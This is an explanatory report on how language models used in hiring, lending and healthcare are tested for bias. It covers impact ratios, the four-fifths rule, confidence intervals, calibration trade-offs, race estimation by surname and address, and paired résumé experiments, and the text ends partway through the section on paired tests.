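# Testing language models for bias in lending, hiring and healthcare, and how often the tests are repeated

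## What is tested, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text (the prompt) and produces text in reply, having learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which. Employers, banks and hospitals now use these models to process job applications, customer files and patient records. A bias test checks whether a system gives some people worse results because of their race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic, or in a pattern that follows one of these characteristics. Academic researchers, vendors, regulators and the institutions themselves run these tests. Much of the difficulty is in defining what they are testing, because the model is usually one part of a longer process.

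### A job application, a loan file and a patient note

Suppose someone applies for an accounting job at a large company. Software first splits the résumé into fields such as employers, dates and degrees. The next step varies, but Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated one plausible design in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. A language model converts the job description and each résumé into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The software then ranks the résumés by how close their embeddings are to that of the job description and keeps the top slice, which was 10% in the simulation. A recruiter sees only those résumés, so an applicant just below the cutoff is rejected without any person having made that decision.

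In lending, the model can play a more direct part by recommending the decision itself. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave a model the credit score, income, loan amount, property value and existing debts from real US mortgage applications. They asked it for a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate from a menu running from 3% to 10%. A lender could also give the model a smaller task, such as summarising payslips and a letter explaining a missed payment, and leave the scoring to a conventional credit model. The language model would then influence the loan only through what its summary included or left out.

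In what hospitals call ambient documentation, software records a consultation and a language model drafts the clinical note from the recording. Later, a model may condense the whole chart for the nurse taking over the shift, write the discharge summary, or suggest a test or treatment to the doctor. If a draft keeps the word "severe" in one patient's account of pain but omits it from another's, the next clinician gets a different impression of their pain. Such differences are harder to test for than differences in hiring scores, because there are no yes-or-no results to count.

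### How many institutions use language models

Most surveys use the term "AI", which also covers predictive models. These are older statistical programs that turn structured data into a single forecast, such as the risk that a borrower defaults or a patient returns to hospital. Counting the two together makes language models seem more widely used than they are, and outside healthcare the published figures can rarely be separated cleanly.

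The best figures on use come from hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models, in 2025. Predictive models were at 69% in the paper's main table but 66% in its text. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported 31.5% for the year before, but counted only language models built into the electronic health record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so this use roughly doubled in a year. The most common use is drafting notes from consultations, at 73% of hospitals, compared with 34% for discharge summaries and 33% for chart summaries for nursing handover. Hospitals also use AI for clinical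 decision support (54%), a category that includes both generative and predictive models.

Individual doctors report less. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice, 28% used chart summaries and 17% used help with diagnosis. (The association's headline figure of 81% adds in the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.)

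Figures for hiring are less consistent. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed its panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organisations used AI of any kind in recruiting. In a March 2026 summary, SHRM (2026) listed résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. Resume Genius (2026), which sells résumé-building software, reported that 58% of hiring managers screen résumés with AI, and Wilson and Caliskan cite an estimate that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring. These figures may differ partly because large companies adopt the tools more often, and partly because a manager who pastes one résumé into a chatbot may be counted in some surveys but not others. The closest figure for language models comes from *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment that also asked its 1,725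 respondents about their own practices. About 36% used AI tools such as ChatGPT for HR work at least weekly, and about 42% said that applicant tracking systems, the older software that stores and filters applications, handled screening frequently or always.

Banks clearly use language models, but nobody has published a good count of those that decide who gets credit. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of surveyed EU banks use general-purpose or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) in dealings with consumers, most often for fraud detection. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of respondents use AI for credit risk modelling, but that figure covers every kind of AI and probably consists largely of predictive models. The Bank of England's older *Artificial intelligence in UK financial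 services* (2024) gives a separate figure for foundation models, the large general models that include language models, which made up 17% of all AI uses.

### The model and the deployed system

The Cambridge researchers also found that 63% of financial firms run internal workflows built on another company's foundation model. About half of hospitals using AI told the American Hospital Association that they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues take this to mean mostly commercial models that the hospital has adapted, for instance by writing its own prompts. One vendor's model can therefore be part of hundreds of different systems. The *deployed system* is the model together with its prompt, data sources, cut-offs and human reviewers, as used in practice. A test of the bare model can give a different result from a test of the deployed system, for at least four reasons.

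The bias a test finds can depend on the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, it approved Black applicants less often than white applicants with otherwise identical files. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates by 60%. The model was the same in both runs, so each result describes the combination of model and prompt.

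Cut-offs matter because small differences in score can become large differences in outcome. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group averages a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes half of the higher-scoring group passes 42% of the other. A higher cut-off that passes only 10% of the higher-scoring group passes about 7% of the other. With no change to the model, the relative gap has nearly doubled, from a sixth to almost a third.

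Many systems also retrieve documents, such as a lender's policy manual or a hospital's treatment guidelines, and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Older formulas for estimating kidney function adjusted the result if the patient was Black. If a system retrieves an outdated guideline containing such a formula, its advice could reflect that adjustment, even if the model would not have suggested it on its own.

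The claim that a human makes the final decision also needs testing. A careful recruiter may select a good candidate despite a poor score, but only if the recruiter sees the résumé. People also often defer to the machine. Wilson and Caliskan warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's judgement as objective and trust it over conflicting human judgements, and argue that a reviewer with prejudices of their own may entrench the discrimination.

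Even within one company, the system may be hard to define, because colleagues who use AI differently are running different systems. Interviewers for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters' use of generative AI, asked each recruiter whether they used a general model or one tailored to the company, whether they used a personal or a business account, and what they did with the output.

Outsiders can seldom test deployed systems directly. Wilson and Caliskan used openly available models as stand-ins for commercial hiring systems because, they note, vendors keep those systems closed. Much public research has the same limitation. A published result about a model, good or bad, is fairly weak evidence about the systems built on it.

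### One test, repeated tests and monitoring

Every part of a deployed system can change after testing. The vendor may replace the model, a manager may rewrite the prompt, or a recession may change who applies for loans. *Drift* is any change over time in the model, its inputs or its results that can make an earlier test misleading.

A one-off test before launch shows how the system behaved that day, and is the only option that can stop a bad system before it affects anybody. A repeated audit runs the test again, either after a fixed period (the *test interval*) or because something has changed, such as the model version (a *triggered test*). In continuous monitoring, the institution tracks live results, such as the share of each group that gets an interview each week, and investigates when they change. This can catch a problem between audits, but it needs a steady flow of decisions and a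 record of each person's race, sex or age, which many institutions do not have.

Surveys often blur these together. According to ONC, the US government's health-technology office, 74% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 had checked at least some of them for bias, and 57% had checked most or all. ONC also found that 79% reported "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", which could mean either a single check a month after launch or continuous monitoring. These figures cover older predictive models. There is some reason to expect less checking of language models. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that had not checked most of their predictive models for accuracy, bias or performance after launch, 28% had already put a language model into the health record.

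### What the law counts as discrimination

A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts different treatment. The list depends on the setting. Three federal statutes matter most in the United States, and all three remain in force in December 2026:

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin; separate statutes cover age (from 40) and disability.
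- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance.
- Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money.

*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as when a system offers a Black applicant a higher interest rate than a white applicant with the same finances. In court, such a claim normally depends on intent. Intent is hard to look for in software, so testers check whether the output changes with the trait.

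*Disparate impact* means that a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Suppose a screening tool rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment. It applies the same rule to men and women, but it will reject more women, because more women leave work to care for children. The employer then has to show that the rule serves a real need of the job. This branch of the law has become politically contested. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though such an order cannot amend a statute.

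A *proxy* is information that reveals a protected trait without stating it. Names and postcodes are the usual examples. Wilson and Caliskan recall a recruiting tool at Amazon that marked down graduates of all-women's colleges. The name of such a college reveals an applicant's sex about as reliably as a direct answer would, so a system can still take sex into account after that question is removed from the application.

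### Group comparisons and paired tests

Testers look for bias in two main ways. In a *group comparison*, they compare the results that real or sample applicants received to see whether they differ between groups. They often express the difference as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In a *paired test*, they give the model two versions of one case that differ only in the signal of a protected trait, such as the name at the top of a résumé. This addresses the narrower question of whether the trait itself changes the result.

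In the mortgage study, different measures of bias gave very different results. In one part of it, Bowen and colleagues asked the model to set interest rates for 1,000 loans that lenders had made, without showing it the borrowers' race. Its rates were 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers on average. After the researchers adjusted for credit score, debt relative to income and loan size relative to property value, the gap fell to about 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether the original 0.30 counts as bias depends on whether those three factors justify it, which is a disparate-impact question that data alone cannot settle. When the researchers disclosed each borrower's race in the prompt, the adjusted gap rose to 0.43 points. The borrowers' finances had not changed, so the increase came from disclosing race, which is the kind of effect a paired test isolates.

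Each method misses things that the other catches. The tool that rejects long employment gaps would pass a paired test, since swapping a man's name for a woman's doesn't change its decision, but a group comparison would expose it. Equal selection rates can hide disparate treatment if the group that the system marks down had stronger applicants.

Some studies combine paired tests and group comparisons. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on the same résumés, as in a paired test, then counted how many from each group ranked in the top 10%, as in a group comparison. The choice of method often depends on access, because a group comparison on live decisions requires the institution's own records, while anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a paired test on it.

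## Comparing outcomes between groups

A group comparison starts with a count of how many people in each group applied and how many got the interview, the loan or the treatment. Some measures need only these counts, but others also require the tester to know which applicants should have succeeded, which is much harder to find out. For example, an employer rarely learns how well the people its system rejected would have done the job.

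### The main measures

In the table below, "selected" people are those who get the favourable result from the system. "Qualified" people are applicants who would do the job well, borrowers who would repay, or patients who need the treatment.

| Measure | Formula for each group | What a difference between groups exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected people ÷ all applicants | One group gets the favourable result less often, for whatever reason |
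| Impact ratio | the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | The same difference, as a proportion |
| True positive rate | qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | The system overlooks good candidates more often in one group |
| False positive rate | unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | The system gives one group the benefit of the doubt more often |
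| Calibration | qualified people with a given score ÷ all people with that score | The same score means different things in different groups |

A true or false positive rate gap is one group's rate minus the other's.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the system advances 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Systems with different true positive rate gaps could produce this same ratio. If 200 men and 150 women are qualified, and the system advances 80% of the qualified people in each group, the gap is zero. If 200 of each are qualified, and the system advances 160 of the qualified men and 120 of the qualified women, the gap is 20 percentage points.

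Auditors use the impact ratio because they can calculate it from live data without knowing the right answer for each applicant. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) defends New York City's choice of the measure for this reason, but warns that equal ratios do not show that a system judged anyone's qualifications accurately. An employer could add points to one group's scores until the ratios matched. *The argument for holistic AI audits* points out that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids this, yet an audit of outcomes alone would not detect it.

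Information about who was qualified is incomplete, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they made and employers see performance only from the people they hired. Testers often use past decisions instead, such as whether a recruiter invited the candidate to interview. A model that has learned the recruiters' prejudices will then look accurate, because it is checked against decisions that reflect the same prejudices.

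Selection rates also leave out the terms of a decision. Two groups of borrowers may get loans equally often but at different interest rates. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that measures based on approvals cannot detect this form of discrimination. To find it, testers have to compare the interest rates, as Bowen and colleagues did in their mortgage study.

### Tools that give scores

Many hiring tools give each candidate a score, say from 0 to 100, and the employer decides how to use it. To calculate an impact ratio, the tester first has to turn each score into a yes or a no, depending on whether it is above the median of the whole sample (the score that splits all candidates into two halves). *The Rules of the City of New York* define a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring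 group. If 55% of men and 44% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.80.

An earlier draft of the city's rules compared average scores instead. The flaw in that method is that the ratio depends on where the scale starts. Averages of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.80, but if the vendor adds 100 points to everybody's score, the ratio becomes 140 ÷ 150, or 0.93, even though no candidate's position has changed.

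The median avoids this problem, but it tests only one cut-off, and the employer may use another. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits, show in *Local Law 144* that a test at the median can hide a large difference between groups. In one of their examples, both groups average 50 points, but one group's scores cluster near the middle while the other's are widely spread. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio at the median is 1. If the standard deviations were 6 and 14 points and the employer interviewed only people who scored above 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second would pass, a ratio of 0.20.

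Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates at a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Testing each model by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four, using the median instead of the company's real cut-off changed whether any group's ratio fell below 0.80. In three of those four, a ratio fell below 0.80 only at the real cut-off. With one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off.

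If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the tester should use it, as Filippi and colleagues accept. For tools without one, they propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting both the average and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. This takes more work, but it is the only version that covers an employer who interviews the top 10% one month and the top 30% the next.

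### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, publishes the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", the disparity on which a disparate-impact claim is based. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability.

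The four-fifths rule is more flexible than its reputation suggests. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may not count if it is based on small numbers. The agencies also look first at the selection process as a whole, and if it passes, they usually leave its separate steps alone. A screening model that rejects too many women might therefore go unnoticed if the interviewers who follow it favour women.

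The rule's legal position is shaky. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, and the department said in its announcement that the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. No final vote had been reported by early December 2026. Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims under it. Testers will probably keep using 0.80 even if the guidelines are rescinded,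 since researchers and vendors have adopted it well beyond federal enforcement.

The threshold is a much more lenient measure of harm when most people succeed. If a lender approves 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.89 and the lender passes comfortably, even though it rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants (20% versus 10%).

### How chance affects the result

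The 500 men and 500 women in the example are a sample, so another 1,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different ratio, even with the same system. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

The usual calculation for a ratio of two rates, the Katz method, works with logarithms:

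1. Take the natural logarithm of the impact ratio. For 0.75, it is −0.288.
2. Calculate the standard error, which is √(1/150 − 1/500 + 1/200 − 1/500), or 0.0876. The 150 and 200 are the people who advanced, and the two 500s are the people who applied.
3. Multiply the standard error by 1.96, which gives 0.172, then subtract this from the logarithm and add it to the logarithm.
4. Convert the two results back from logarithms. The interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.89.

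The whole interval lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between men and women. But the interval includes 0.80, so the true ratio could be on either side of the four-fifths line, and reporting only "0.75, fail" would overstate the evidence. With these selection rates, it would take roughly 3,500 applicants of each sex to bring the top of the interval below 0.80.

With 50 men and 50 women and the same rates, 20 men and 15 women advance. The ratio is still 0.75, but the interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.29, which is compatible with both severe discrimination against women and some advantage for them. If one more woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.80 and no longer below the threshold.

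Small samples produce errors in both directions under the four-fifths rule. If a system advances men and women at the same true rate of 40%, and 50 of each apply, the lower observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the higher in more than a third of samples. If the true ratio between the two rates is instead 0.75, which is below the threshold, the system will still pass in nearly four out of ten samples. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed large errors of both kinds soon after the government introduced its guidelines.

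One response is to require statistical significance as well as a low ratio. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found that the four-fifths rule on its own often raises false alarms and that adding a significance test removes many of them. However, requiring both also means that more real disparities go unnoticed. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several significance tests on small samples and judged them all to be of limited value because they often miss a difference that exists. A non-significant result in a sample of 100 is therefore very weak evidence that the system is fair. Testers should publish the confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty that a pass or fail result leaves out.

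### Small and overlapping groups

A system can treat women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole fairly well, but treat Black women badly. Testers look for this by dividing applicants by both race and sex, which quickly makes the groups small. An employer with 1,000 applicants may have 30 Hispanic women and four Native American men.

Dividing people into more groups also makes it more likely that one of them will appear disadvantaged by chance. If an audit compares fourteen groups (two sexes by seven racial categories) with 50 people in each, and the true selection rate is 40% in every group, chance alone will typically put the lowest group near 28% and the highest near 52%. The lowest impact ratio will then be about 0.55, even though the system is unbiased. Many audits use this lowest ratio as their headline figure, so readers need to know how many groups the auditor compared and how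 large they were.

New York City's rules let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason and the group's numbers, according to National Law Review. This prevents some false alarms but leaves the smallest groups without an impact ratio, even though they may be the people a model has the least data about. The EEOC guidelines suggest looking instead at results over a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere, which helps only if the system stayed the same throughout.

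Sometimes it is better to use a method other than impact ratios. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a team that calculated these ratios for models judging job candidates and found them too imprecise for firm conclusions. The team switched to paired tests, which need fewer cases because differences between candidates cannot add noise to the result.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

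Even with more data, some of the measures in the table conflict when the groups differ in their *base rate*, meaning the share of people who are qualified or who have the illness the model is meant to detect.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to label patients "high risk" or "low risk" for a serious infection. In both group A and group B, 80% of patients labelled high risk turn out to have the infection, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. The model is therefore calibrated, which means a doctor can interpret the label the same way for both groups. But the infection is more common in group A (50%) than in group B (32%).

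| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 50 | 32 |
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 40 infected | 20, of whom 16 infected |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 infected | 80, of whom 16 infected |
| True positive rate | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 68 = 6% |

The model misses a fifth of the infected patients in group A and half of those in group B. An infected patient in group B has good reason to call this unfair, even though each label is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

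Suppose the hospital switches to a model with equal error rates. In each group, it catches 80% of infected patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. In group A, a high-risk label still means an 80% chance of infection. In group B, the model flags about 26 infected patients and 14 healthy ones, so the same label means a chance of only about 65%, and the model is no longer calibrated across the groups. A doctor who responds to the label the same way in both groups will give more unnecessary treatment in group B.

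Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reduces the conflict to one equation:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The figures for group B fit the formula, since (0.32 ÷ 0.68) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.06.

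Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Using data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova showed that both claims were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a program with equally reliable labels was bound to have unequal error rates.

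In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version for scores with any number of levels. They considered three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who have the condition, and the same average score across groups for people who do not. All three can be met only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. A system that approximately meets all three must be approximately in one of those two situations. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including a doctor's judgement.

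A vendor with a reasonably good product can often find a measure on which it looks fair, and a critic can often find one on which it looks unfair. The choice of measure should depend on which error does the most harm. For a dangerous and treatable infection, missing ill patients is usually worse than treating healthy ones, so a gap in true positive rates deserves the most attention. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted risk has a stronger reason to insist on calibration, because without it one group pays higher rates than its risk justifies. The choice between these measures can't be settled mathematically, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one.

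The theorem does not justify every gap between groups, because a system can have both unequal error rates and poor calibration. A difference in base rates may itself come from biased records, for example if doctors have tested one group for the infection less often.

### When the tester does not know applicants' race

All of these measures require a group label for every person. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but lenders that offer credit cards or car loans usually do not, and many job applicants leave the question blank. New York's hiring audits count people whose category is unknown separately and exclude them from the ratios. If the people who decline to answer differ from the rest, the ratios will be off by an amount nobody can calculate.

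The alternative is to estimate race. The standard US method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. It works as follows for one applicant, with invented figures:

1. **Surname.** The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of common surnames. Suppose that 50% of people with the applicant's surname are Black, 40% are white and 10% belong to other groups.
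2. **Address.** Software matches the address to a census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. The tester looks up what share of each group's national population lives there. Suppose it is 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 2 in every 100,000 people from other groups.
3. **Combination.** Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 50 × 4 = 200, 40 × 1 = 40 and 10 × 2 = 20.
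4. **Probabilities.** Dividing each product by their total, 260, gives a 77% probability that the applicant is Black, 15% that the applicant is white and 8% for the other groups.
5. **Use in the test.** The tester either assigns the applicant to the likeliest group or counts the applicant as 0.77 of a Black person and 0.15 of a white person when adding up each group's selection rate.

The third step assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives, which is only roughly true. The method works better for Hispanic and Asian Americans, many of whom have distinctive surnames, than for Black and white Americans, who share many surnames. Estimates for Black and white Americans therefore depend heavily on address and are least reliable in mixed neighbourhoods. The method works poorly for Native Americans and people of several races, and a surname acquired by marriage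 can make the estimate wrong. It gives no information about sex, age or disability.

Wrong race labels usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 40% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, and a tenth of those labelled white are really Black, the observed rates become 39% for white applicants and 32% for Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.82, and a system that should have failed the four-fifths rule passes. Counting each person as a fraction of each group doesn't fully solve this, because a Black and a white applicant with the same surname and census tract get identical fractions, and the comparison can't detect any difference in how the system treats them.

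The error can also exaggerate the gap in loan approvals. The method is most likely to label Black applicants white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and these applicants may have higher incomes than other Black applicants. If so, those who remain in the "Black" group are poorer than Black applicants in general, which makes the gap look larger. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this error because it accounts only for chance in who applied. A careful tester checks the method on a subset of people who have stated their race and reports how much the results based on inferred race differ from those based on stated race.

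### The Eightfold study of real applicants

Data with declared race, declared sex and a known outcome are rare outside the companies that run hiring software. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to compare nine general language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score, and found that it performed best.

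They used roughly 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés. Each language model received the résumé, the job description and a prompt with criteria such as relevant experience and an instruction not to judge candidates on protected traits. They counted a candidate as selected if the model's score for that candidate was at or above the model's median score. To measure accuracy, they compared the scores with what had happened to the candidates, counting an on-site interview, an offer or a job as success. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 0.50. The other columns show the lowest impact ratio for any group.

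| Model | Accuracy | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score (Eightfold) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Deepseek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The other four language models had race ratios between 0.64 and 0.79. No language model reached 0.80 for race and sex combined. GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically, and more equally than Match Score did, but its ratio for race was still low, so a good result on one trait doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

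These figures are useful, but they don't show that the language models discriminated. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of white candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. The impact ratio compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, so much of the disparity reflects how well Asian candidates scored. If Black candidates were compared with white candidates instead, their ratio would be 0.96. The 95% interval around GPT-4o's lowest race ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, so it is uncertain whether the model even fails the four-fifths rule. Candidates also chose which jobs to apply for, as Anzenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and the groups may have differed in how well they matched those jobs.

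The comparison with Match Score has further weaknesses. Language models tend to give many candidates the same score, and everyone tied at the median counted as selected. As a result, GPT-4o passed about 68% of candidates and Llama 4-Maverick only about 54%. Selecting a larger share of candidates pulls impact ratios towards 1, so the models' ratios are not directly comparable. All of these shares were also far larger than that of an employer who interviews one applicant in ten, and Match Score's impact ratio of 0.96 may not hold at that level. Its measured accuracy may also be too high. The data came from Eightfold's own bias audit, and if the recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when deciding whom to interview, the ratings helped to create the outcomes used to measure that accuracy.

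Match Score was trained on hiring data, whereas each language model was given a single prompt with no examples. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison because both Match Score and the applicants' records are private. The study is decent evidence that an employer should not let an untested general model screen applicants, but much weaker evidence for buying Eightfold's model.

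## Testing with paired applications that differ in one trait

The gaps in the Eightfold study could have several explanations because real applicants differ in many ways. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the signal of a protected trait.

### The 2004 résumé experiment

Social scientists developed this method to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Each employer typically received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one had a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other had a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for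 every 15 with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, the content of the résumés could not explain the gap.

Researchers had already run written tests of this kind, mainly in the United Kingdom. Others had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but two actors never match exactly, and the actors knew the study's purpose.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés, because an employer who got the same one under two names would probably have noticed. They relied on a large sample to even out the differences between résumés. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so a tester can submit the same résumé under both names. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early test of ChatGPT, counted this as an advantage and also assumed that the model would not detect the experiment, which has since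 become doubtful.

### From the case to the result

The tester first chooses real or invented cases. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. Real files contain details that can contradict the identity the tester assigns, so the researchers removed titles, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife. Invented cases avoid this work but may be less varied than real ones. Rozado (2026) acknowledged this limitation in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, which used 700 CVs written by language models.

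*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains how to keep qualifications separate from identity by writing a neutral candidate profile first and then adding the trait. It warns that a language model asked to add the trait may also add stereotypes. Lukk (2026) hand-wrote every request in *FairFund-Bench*, a test of how models distribute charitable aid, to keep the models' biases out of the material.

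The cases should also be borderline. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that most of the models tested shortlisted every candidate, which left no differences to measure.

Next, the tester inserts the signal. Each kind of signal can change something other than the protected trait:

| Signal | Example | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trait | "a 38-year-old Black woman" | The model may answer more carefully because the prompt mentions race |
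| Name | Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington | The model's impression of the person's social class |
| Pronoun or title | "she", "Ms" | The impression made by listing pronouns at all |
| Address | Two neighbourhoods of one city | Likely income, property values, distance from work |
| Activities | Volunteering for a Vietnamese community group | The amount of relevant experience |

In Rozado's tests, language models chose candidates with pronouns after their names over candidates without them 53% of the time, and listing pronouns helped both men and women. A tester who adds "she/her" to one version of an application therefore has to add "he/him" to the other.

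Age is especially hard to isolate because older applicants usually have more experience. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a test of three models on résumés, found a preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had constructed the résumés.

The tester should then check that the model can identify the trait from the signal, because otherwise equal treatment is very little evidence that the model is unbiased. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity.

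Finally, the tester runs each version several times in separate conversations, because models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed determines the particular random choices. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models the same patient under eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They compared each of the other identities with the white man on the same case and, where the software allowed it, with the same seed, so that some of the randomness would cancel out.

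### Why pairing detects smaller gaps

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of résumés. Version A advances 300 times and version B 280 times, as follows:

| | B advances | B is rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A advances | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| A is rejected | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

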